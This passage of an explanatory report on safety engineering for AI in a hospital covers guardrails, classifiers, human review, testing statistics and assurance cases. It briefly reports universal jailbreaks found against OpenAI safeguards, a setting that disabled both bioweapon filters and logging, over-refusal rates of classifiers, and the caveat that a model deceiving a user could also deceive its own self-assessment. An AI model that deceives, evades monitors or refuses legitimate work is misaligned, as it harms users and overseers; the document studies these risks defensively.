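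For the canteen chat, the hospital can choose a default that needs no model. Any message the software doesn't recognise gets a fixed reply with the emergency number and directions to the nearest member of staff. Questions about food also get the kitchen's number. Visitors would find this less pleasant than a conversation, but the hospital can test every reply, and an emergency message still gets an answer if the content router fails.

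## Setting guardrails of different strength

A request can reach the right model and still get a wrong answer. Whether that answer does harm depends on the guardrails, which are controls that check or limit a model's inputs, outputs, or actions. A prompt instruction to be careful with doses and a program that holds back a tenfold overdose are both guardrails, but they offer very different protection. The hospital therefore needs a way to rank guardrails before it assigns them to tiers.

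*AI Guardrails*, a white paper by McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, tries to make the word "guardrail" more precise (University of York, *New white paper*, 2024). It applies ideas from safety engineering to AI, particularly general-purpose models. It separates controls outside the model from controls inside it and ranks controls in a five-step order of preference.

### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has long used such an order, called the hierarchy of controls. A factory that works with a toxic solvent should first try to stop using it, and should hand out masks only when no better measure is workable. The hospital can rank its measures the same way.

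| Step, most preferred first | In the factory | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop using the solvent | The canteen chat gives no advice about medicines |
| Substitute something safer | Use a harmless solvent | Ordinary software, not the model, copies the list of medicines into the discharge letter |
| Engineer a barrier | Enclose the machine | A program holds any prescription above the maximum dose |
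| Set rules for people | Train staff and limit their hours | A doctor reads every letter before it leaves |
| Protect the person exposed | Hand out masks | The ward monitors the patient's breathing and keeps naloxone, which reverses morphine |

The upper steps are stronger mainly because they don't depend on anyone doing the right thing at the moment of danger. An instruction in a prompt belongs low in this order, even though engineers write it. It works only if the model follows it, just as a notice on a factory wall works only if workers follow it.

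The drone example in *AI Guardrails* is well suited to a control outside the model. A winged aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and no longer produces enough lift. Conventional software can compare the measured angle and speed with known limits and correct any command that would exceed them, regardless of why the model gave the command.

Sepsis treatment, another of the paper's examples, is harder to guard. Habli and colleagues put the control inside the model by retraining it to avoid sudden changes in dose. Such changes became much rarer, but retraining can't guarantee that the model will avoid one with the next patient. A program outside the model could prevent them all by comparing each dose with the last and blocking any change above a set limit. But clinicians also made some sudden changes, which some patients may have needed. The program also can't check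 whether a dose within the limit is right, because no simple formula gives the right dose.

An outside check is impossible if nobody can write down what counts as an error. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that a fault can be caught while the system runs only if the requirements are well defined. They also point out that many checkers need AI of their own to observe the relevant facts. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles needs their positions, which usually come from a trained model. In such cases engineers can try controls inside the model, a second model of a different kind, or tighter limits on where the system operates, but all of these are harder to assure than a simple arithmetic check.

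### A simple guard around a complex model

Safety engineers prefer to prevent faults. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, they typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Bloomfield and Rushby write that this takes near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They therefore accept that the model will make mistakes and add a guard, a simpler component that engineers can assure by conventional means, to stop those mistakes before they do harm.

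The guard pattern shifts the burden of proof from the model to the guard. Suppose the general model proposes paracetamol doses for children, and the hospital sets a limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram. For a 20-kilogram child, a short program calculates a limit of 300 milligrams, so if the model proposes 3,000, the program holds the prescription. The hospital must show that the program always runs, has the right limit and weight, and can't be bypassed. It doesn't have to show why the model wrote 3,000 or how often it makes such errors. The strictest version assumes nothing about the model's reliability, so the safety argument would have to hold even if the model's answers were random. The system wouldn't release an overdose in that case, though it would be useless because the guard would constantly hold prescriptions.

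The proof covers only what the guard checks. The paracetamol program would pass a dose of 30 milligrams, which is too small to help the child, unless the hospital also set a minimum. It would pass 300 milligrams for a child with liver failure unless it had a lower limit for such patients. A guard that reads only the model's answers can't catch an overdose that the model fails to mention, so the hospital's guard has to check the prescription itself, whether or not the model raises a warning.

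Some guards need AI to read their input, for example to turn a photographed prescription into numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby would put a simpler guard around that AI, and repeat this until the last guard is conventional software. The hospital can more easily make doctors enter the drug, dose and unit in separate fields, so that the guard has nothing to interpret.

The pattern does not work for a diagnosis. If a model attributes chest pain to a pulled muscle when the patient has a blood clot in the lung, its answer is plausible, well written and within every numerical limit. A program that could recognise the mistake would have to weigh the symptoms, history and test results, so it would be about as complex as the model and as hard to assure. A simple program can still enforce a narrower rule, such as forbidding the system to close a chest pain case until a clinician has recorded a decision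 about clots. That rule makes a clot harder to overlook, but the diagnosis can still be wrong.

Other researchers put more effort into assuring the model itself, through careful training, internal controls and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. They see merit in it but think its assessments of possible harm are often unrealistic. They place the two approaches at the ends of a spectrum, and a diagnostic system would have to be nearer the trustworthiness end than a dose check.

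A guard also protects only against the hazards its designers thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who analysed an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used it. Such hazards can lead to failures even when every component, including the guard, meets its specification.

### Invented legal citations

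Checking whether a cited court case exists is a nearly ideal task for a guardrail, because a program can look up the name and number in a legal database without interpreting the law. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases a model made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Lee counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October (2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

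Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter after 54 of its 92 days, a pace that would give about 200, though late entries may raise that. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Both judgements are reasonable, but the database can include only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

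An existence check would also miss an inaccurate description of a real case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyers admitted the next day that they had used an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

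A law firm could build three checks of very different strength:

- **Does the case exist?** A database lookup answers this almost perfectly.
- **Do the quoted words appear in it?** A text search answers this, apart from small differences in punctuation or editing.
- **Does the case support the claim?** Someone has to read it and understand the argument, so the checker is either a lawyer or another model.

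If firms automate only the first two, most remaining errors will be of the third kind. A brief with 40 real citations also looks more trustworthy than one with a few fake ones, so a judge or an opponent may read the descriptions less carefully. Firms should therefore tell their lawyers what the software has checked, and avoid a green tick that appears to cover the whole citation.

### Guardrails in current products

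The main AI companies already run elaborate guardrails, most of which catch people who want help with something harmful. Unlike the paracetamol program, the checker in these guardrails is usually a trained model, like the AI it checks.

OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. As the model writes, a classifier checks its activations for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If the classifier finds one, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each model.

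A second system scans every conversation. Its fast classifier passes messages about biology or cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which can block a reply. On test cases OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards for many different requests. The best one it found worked 10% of the time before OpenAI strengthened the defences and never afterwards. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' outputs and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, and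 the institute expects that further testing would turn up similar ones.

Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused, with a one-sentence reason. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms in 1% of cases. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so harmful conversations that the classifier overlooked don't count as misses.

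The method needs little extra computing because the server still holds its calculations for the conversation when Claude starts the assessment. The increase is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, with the same false alarm rate. Claude also did almost as well on kinds of misuse that the researchers had removed from its training examples.

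Self-assessment works far less well for blocking attacks as they happen. It lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team. 凤凰网 reports that one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

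This is useful for catching a persistent abuser, but it would be a poor way to catch an overdose, because the nurse may give the drug before anyone reads the flag. Anthropic also states that self-assessment can't reliably monitor Claude's own behaviour and can't do the blocking alone, as 吕 (2026) reports in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* for a Chinese business news service. A model that deceived a user in its answer could do the same in its assessment.

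Guardrails also require extra computing power and block some legitimate requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier classifier system that increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and presents a replacement with much lower figures for both. If a hospital used a model to check 2,000 prescriptions a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean the model declined to check about eight of them.

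A more basic problem for the hospital is that most of these systems are designed to detect bad intentions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from users whose harmless request carries a high risk of unintended harm, and gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of the second. 吕 draws a similar contrast between self-assessment and the Wan lawsuit, in which nobody was trying to misuse the chatbot. A misuse classifier given a pharmacist's question about morphine and a wrong answer will probably flag nothing, since the request is legitimate and the answer is polite.

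A few guardrails protect ordinary users. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and directs the user to professional support. The classifier only has to detect that a person may be in danger, which is easier than judging whether medical advice is correct.

### When the model and the checker fail together

Two layers of protection are worth much less if they fail on the same cases. Suppose a model makes an error in one answer out of 100, and a checker misses 2% of errors. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the error, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

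0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

Now suppose that 20% of the model's errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares. It misses all of those, and still misses 2% of the rest:

0.01 × (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.00216, or about one in 460.

At 2,000 prescriptions a day, that is the difference between 146 undetected errors a year and nearly 1,600. Improving the checker's general accuracy hardly helps, because even if it caught every error outside the blind spot, one answer in 500 would still be wrong and undetected. Halving the blind spot alone would reduce that to about one in 850. The hospital should therefore pay for a checker that works differently from the model before it pays for a slightly more accurate one.

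Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Nobody has published one for most AI guardrails, but OpenAI's test results give a hint. In biology, the check on the user's prompt missed 12.3% of the test cases and the check on the model's output missed 10.3%. Judging by the numbers, the overall figure seems to count a case as caught when either check catches it. If so, and if the misses were unrelated, the whole system should have missed about 1.3% of the cases, but it missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the two checks missed 25.1% and 20.2%, so the system should have missed about 5%, but it missed 19.4%. If either check is enough, the output check also missed about three-quarters of the cybersecurity cases that the prompt check missed.

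For biology, OpenAI develops its classifiers separately from the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It does this to "decorrelate our safeguards", so that they are less likely to fail together. Self-assessment is more exposed to shared failures, because the same weights produce both the answer and the assessment of it. Claude also learned to write its assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude can't detect problems that the stronger model missed.

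A single setting can also disable more than one layer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the blocking of dangerous biology content for roughly 50,000 contractors. It also turned off the logging that should have revealed the filter wasn't blocking anything, so the flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Even when two checks are designed differently, the hospital should make sure that no single setting, account or administrator can turn off both.

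The hospital's conventional dose program runs separately from the AI model, but both may use the same patient data. If a nurse types the wrong weight for a child, both may approve the wrong dose. The program could catch this error by comparing the weight with the child's age and earlier measurements.

### Human review as a guardrail

People and models misread different things, which makes people attractive as checkers. They lose much of this advantage when they see the model's answer first.

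In *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation with software that warned of errors. When the warnings were correct, the students missed 38% fewer prescribing errors in the simplest scenarios than they did with no software. When the software failed to warn them of an error, they missed 33% more. They had in effect relied on the software for part of the checking, and the hospital's pharmacists might do the same with a dose check that is usually right.

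Experience helps reviewers catch a model's errors, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Choosing a grade on a fine scale is harder than spotting a tenfold overdose, so these figures don't apply directly to a pharmacy. But a reviewer who misses more than half of a model's errors is a far weaker guardrail than the 2% checker in the calculation.

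A pharmacist who writes down a judgement before seeing the model's gives the hospital something close to an independent check. Doing this for every prescription would take up most of the time the model saves, but doing it for a random sample would show whether the pharmacists still catch errors the model misses.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Utah-approved pilot that reduces human review in stages. In the pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

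After the 100th patient, the AI's choice of treatment is no longer reviewed before the patient receives it. Later review can reveal a pattern of mistakes for the company to correct, but each patient may already have the cream. Under the hospital's five questions, that should move the task up a tier unless the harm is small or reversible. Here it mostly is, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but the same three-stage pilot would be reckless for morphine. The short list is a control from the top of the hierarchy, and it probably improves safety more than the weekly sample does.

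The thresholds are also based on the number of patients rather than on results. A hundred prescriptions without incident are weak evidence about rare harms, and if the physicians saw the AI's choice before approving them, they may have agreed too easily. A stronger rule would loosen oversight only after the physicians had shown they could catch errors, such as mistakes deliberately planted among the prescriptions.

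### What happens when a guardrail fires

Every guardrail needs a safe action to take. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which comes to a halt when it fails. A hospital often has no equivalent, because withholding a drug can kill, as an overdose can. A child who has swallowed pesticide needs a dose of atropine that any maximum-dose program would flag. A guardrail that holds a prescription must therefore alert a person at once and let them override the hold and record a reason.

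Frequent overrides are a warning sign. If pharmacists override 95 of every 100 holds, the limit is probably too low, and they will soon override the other five without reading them. The hospital should correct the limit rather than tell the pharmacists to pay more attention, which is a measure lower in the hierarchy.

Most guardrails for the canteen chat can be imprecise, since wrongly blocking a question barely inconveniences a visitor. A doctor can resolve doubts about the discharge letters, so software can point out a discrepancy and leave the decision to her. Only the dose check needs a guardrail that meets the tier 3 standard by itself.

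| Task | Guardrail | What it can't catch | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: canteen chat | Software accepts only questions about menus and rooms | A medical question worded as a question about food | The visitor gets a fixed reply with the emergency number and the nearest member of staff |
| A: canteen chat | The chat's account can change only room bookings | A booking for the wrong room | The booking system rejects the change and records the attempt |
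| B: discharge letters | Software copies the medicines from the record, and flags any drug or dose in the model's text that differs | A wrong explanation of why a drug was changed, or an error already in the record | The doctor sees the difference highlighted and can't sign until she resolves it |
| B: discharge letters | A doctor reads the draft | Plausible errors, especially late in a shift | She corrects the draft, and the hospital counts the correction |
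| C: dose check | A conventional program compares the dose with limits for weight and kidney function | A dose within the limits that is wrong for this patient, or a wrong weight that looks plausible | The prescription waits, an alarm goes to the pharmacist, and an override needs a reason |
| C: dose check | The general model looks for problems the program can't detect | Its own blind spots | A warning appears in a separate list, and the prescription doesn't wait |
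| C: dose check | Software confirms that the model replied in time | A prompt but wrong reply | The screen shows "not checked by the model", and the pharmacist checks by hand |
| C: dose check | A pharmacist judges a random sample before seeing the model's answer | Errors outside the sample | A second pharmacist settles any disagreement, and the hospital records who was right |

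## Testing each tier and arguing that it is safe

The hospital still has to show that its guardrails work and that the model behind them is good enough for each task. Ordinary testing is nearly enough for the canteen chat but not for the dose check, where the hospital wants to rule out much rarer failures. Ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

### How many tests a claim needs

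Suppose the general model misses each dangerous overdose with probability *p*, and the hospital tests it on *n* unrelated overdoses. The probability that the model catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants to rule out any *p* that would make such a clean result unlikely, say less than 5% likely. At the boundary,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

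The hospital handles 2,000 prescriptions a day. If one in 1,000 contains a dangerous overdose, the wards produce two real test cases a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, with no failure | Time to collect them from real overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 years |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4,100 years |

Correct prescriptions don't count towards these totals, because they contain no overdose for the model to miss. The pharmacists therefore have to write test cases with overdoses or take them from old incident reports. Producing a few thousand this way is a lot of work but feasible.

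Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, and the claim contains both judgements. At 95% confidence, a model exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in 20. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4,600 tests without a miss instead of 3,000. Allowing one miss at 95% confidence takes about 4,700. If the engineers change the model or its prompt after a miss, they have to start counting again, because they ran the earlier tests on a different system.

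A model also has to be much better than the claim requires to have a fair chance of passing. A model that misses one overdose in 4,300 would fail the 3,000-case test half the time.

For the canteen chat, the hospital might accept one wrong answer in 100, and somebody can write 300 test questions about menus and rooms in a few days. The discharge letters need a different kind of test because the hospital assumed, when it sorted its tasks, that one draft in 200 omits a change of medicine. At that rate, the chance of finding no omissions in 600 drafts is only about one in 20. It makes more sense to read 2,000 drafts, expect about ten omissions, and measure how many the doctors catch.

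The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the pharmacists take 30 real overdoses and change the patient's name and ward 100 times in each, the resulting 3,000 prompts are equivalent to closer to 30 independent trials.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers aim for the most dangerous failures to occur less than once per billion hours of operation. By the same rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 342 years, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

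Butler and Finelli, at NASA, examined possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but they showed that this also needs far too much testing. Another is to combine several programs that different teams wrote for the same job. If three programs each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and 3,000 hours of testing for each would be enough. But Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers cannot assume this independence, and the hospital could not assume it for two copies of one model either.

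Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that the most critical requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

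Aircraft software has an excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby say the industry relies mostly on reviewing code, analysing it without running it, and testing it, all of which are slow and expensive. These methods work because people can read the code and understand why it behaves as it does.

An argument from design can also be much stronger than a statistical one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Pointing out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is far more convincing than calculating that a dangerous arrangement of fuel is very unlikely. The hospital has a few arguments of this kind. For example, the canteen chat's account has no permission to change patients' records, so the hospital doesn't need to watch 3 million conversations to see whether one of them does. It has no such argument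 for the general model's judgement about doses, which it can only test from the outside.

### Whether success in everyday chat counts

A provider could offer the hospital its model's everyday use as a large test record. Millions of people use the model every day, and most get useful answers from the same weights that check doses. Embedded engineers call this kind of argument "proven in use". For example, a supplier might argue that its operating system can be trusted with a safety function because it has run long enough in other products without failure.

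The trouble is that a failure rate belongs to a model together with a mix of inputs. Suppose a model gets one ordinary question in 10,000 wrong, but one dose question in ten. If one chat question in 1,000 is about doses, the overall error rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. In the pharmacy, where every request concerns a dose, the same model fails one time in ten. Nothing about it has changed except the questions.

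The 3/*n* rule still works if the hospital counts only the relevant trials. If 1,000 of a million flawless conversations were about doses, those 1,000 support a dose error rate below three in 1,000. That holds only if somebody checked the 1,000 answers, which hardly anybody does in ordinary chat. The questions must also resemble the hospital's prescriptions, which involve the patient's kidney function and other medicines.

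Changing who asks the questions can affect a model's performance as much as changing the subject. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and advice on urgency when it worked alone, but did much worse when people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misunderstood the first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

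An update can also improve accuracy more on some mixes of prompts than on others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, gives results for three sets of difficult prompts: one heavy on facts, one of conversations that users had flagged for errors, and one of high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller of the two new models cut factual errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the others. This pattern favors the hospital, but another update could easily show the opposite.

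Performance on everyday tasks can still help the hospital decide which models to test, since a model that often misread numbers in recipes would be a poor candidate for reading prescriptions. Bloomfield and Rushby compare general quality checks on software to checking the quality of the metal in an aircraft part. The part needs good metal, but that doesn't show that it will hold. For the same reason, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

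Some evidence from one tier also holds in another because it doesn't depend on what people ask the model. If the hospital has shown that its logs record every request, or that an account can't exceed its permissions, it doesn't need to repeat that work for each task that uses the same logs or accounts. Evidence of a failure also transfers better than evidence of a success. If the model misreads "10 U" of insulin as 100 in a discharge letter, the pharmacists should add that case to the dose check's tests the same day. Correct readings of "10 U" in 50 letters would be much weaker evidence of how the model reads a prescription.

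### The ChatGPT Health triage study

Even in a test of only medical questions, the average score can hide failures on the most dangerous cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls an independent stress test of how well OpenAI's health product judged urgency.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, or 960 responses. Three physicians had decided in advance which answers were right on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency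 department now. Half the texts had one right answer, and the rest had two acceptable ones.

ChatGPT Health was right about 81% of the time when any acceptable answer counted as correct. For texts with only one right answer, its results varied greatly by urgency.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
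| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, the model told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. An average over real traffic would hide these errors even more, because real traffic includes fewer emergencies.

An improvement in average accuracy can also hide a worse result on emergencies. When the researchers added laboratory results and other findings, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low also rose, from 46.9% to 56.2%. The increase in underrated emergencies could easily be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have known to investigate it.

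OpenAI replied that the study's design does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold (Healthcare Brew, 2026). It also said that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk (Gizmodo) and that it was still improving the product before a wider release (Medical Economics). The researchers did make ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters from a single message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by running the same 60 texts through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models rated urgency too low in 17% of emergency responses. The figure was 50% when the researchers reworded the texts as patients might write them and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same reworded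 texts with a letter.

Many of the free answers were conditional, such as advice to measure blood sugar now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. The graders had to assign each of these to one of the four steps, and counted every disputed one as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor might well consider some of these conditional answers good first replies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that the headline figure is based on few cases. The 64 emergency responses came from four texts about two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma patient clearly belonged in the emergency department. The hospital should treat such a result as evidence about two conditions, much like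 the 30 overdoses with changed names.

The criticism is strong enough that nobody should quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Even without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health told patients with ketoacidosis to wait in 5 of 32 responses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, and they warn against reading their audit as proof that any model's advice is safe. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such errors in 128 responses. ChatGPT Health seems to be weaker on emergencies that look mild at first, and a random sample of health questions would contain few of those.

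Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still err more often on high-risk cases than on average. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4.7% of 150 respiratory cases too low, and 8.0% of the 50 high-risk ones. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Part of the gap arises because cases already at the bottom of the scale cannot be rated too low, which reduces the overall rate.

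The model's stated confidence does not help find these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses that rated a psychiatric emergency too low. The chatbots had declared high confidence in all 23, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a pharmacist would have caught none of them.

### Testing the dose check as the ward will use it

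The replication shows why the hospital should test the model with the exact prompt and answer format that the dose check uses. In one experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma case 50 times. It recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. If the pharmacists test the model in a chat window and the engineers then make it answer only "warn" or "pass", the tests will not have covered the system used on the ward.

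Reasoning settings need the same care, because many models can reason briefly or at length. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it offers users, since that covers the vast majority of use, and its capability assessments at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Both choices are cautious, and evaluators should likewise use the lowest setting to test whether a model protects people and the highest to test how much it could help an attacker.

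To find out whether the dose check is safe, the hospital should test it at the lowest setting that could ever apply, including any the software falls back to when the servers are busy. It should also test the normal setting, because more reasoning doesn't always help. In a small extension of their study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Claude Opus scored 86.7% without extended reasoning but 81.7% with it, mostly because extended reasoning led it to send more people to urgent care than necessary. They ran this comparison only once and offer the result as a hypothesis.

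The hospital can't take its failure rate from the provider's tests, even careful ones. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and says the error rates don't represent average traffic. Test results can also differ from what happens in use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's messages were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried the update on real users, it saw no corresponding increase in bad responses. It released the update and said it would investigate the difference.

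### Eight steps, and who can take them

Tests can only show whether a system meets its requirements, so somebody has to write the requirements first. Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps.

| Step | What it means for the dose check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Wards, staff, patient records and the errors they contain | The hospital |
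| 2. State what the system must do | Warn the pharmacist before a wrong dose leaves the pharmacy | The hospital |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | Missed overdoses, late warnings, too many false alarms | The hospital |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Hold every dose above the limit, and show when the model hasn't replied | The hospital |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Go through past incidents and ask whether each requirement would have helped | The hospital |
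| 6. Specify how the system works | Rules for the conventional program, but nothing comparable for the model | The hospital, for the program only |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Review and test the program, and test the model from outside | The hospital, with help from the provider |
| 8. Make the case that it is safe | Put the claims and evidence together | The hospital, partly relying on the provider |

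The provider of a general model can't do the first five steps because it doesn't know where people will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby assign these steps to the developers of each application. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for anyone, since even the provider lacks a detailed understanding of how the model produces an answer. A provider that sells a version for hospitals could do more of the early work, but it still wouldn't know each hospital's staffing or how often its nurses mistype a patient's weight.

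The steps also repeat, because a safeguard can create new hazards. Engineers who install a fire suppression system in an aircraft, for example, then have to consider what happens if it fails. The general model's extra warnings are this kind of safeguard, because some of them are false alarms.

Bloomfield and Rushby find that current AI safety frameworks omit much of this. Even "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees, explicitly covers only the first, fourth and seventh steps. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that providers work through some representative applications in detail and ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people who build on it.

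### An assurance case for the dose check

The eighth step produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its older name is a safety case. According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries adopted them after their own disasters.

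The top claim has to say what "safe enough" means. Comparing the system with current practice is one way to do this. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for spotting wildfires that must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The hospital could make this claim:

*On these wards, with a pharmacist releasing every drug, fewer dangerous doses reach patients than before the dose check, and no dose above its set limit leaves the pharmacy unless a person has recorded a reason.*

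The claim about limits depends on the conventional program, and the claim comparing the system with earlier practice depends partly on the general model. The hospital supports these two claims with seven smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Who it rests on | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital has found the ways the dose check could contribute to a death | Hazard analysis with pharmacists, nurses and engineers | Hospital | Everyone involved may have the same blind spots |
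| 2. The program holds every dose above its limit | Code review, tests around each limit, two pharmacists' check of the limits | Hospital | The weight in the record may be wrong |
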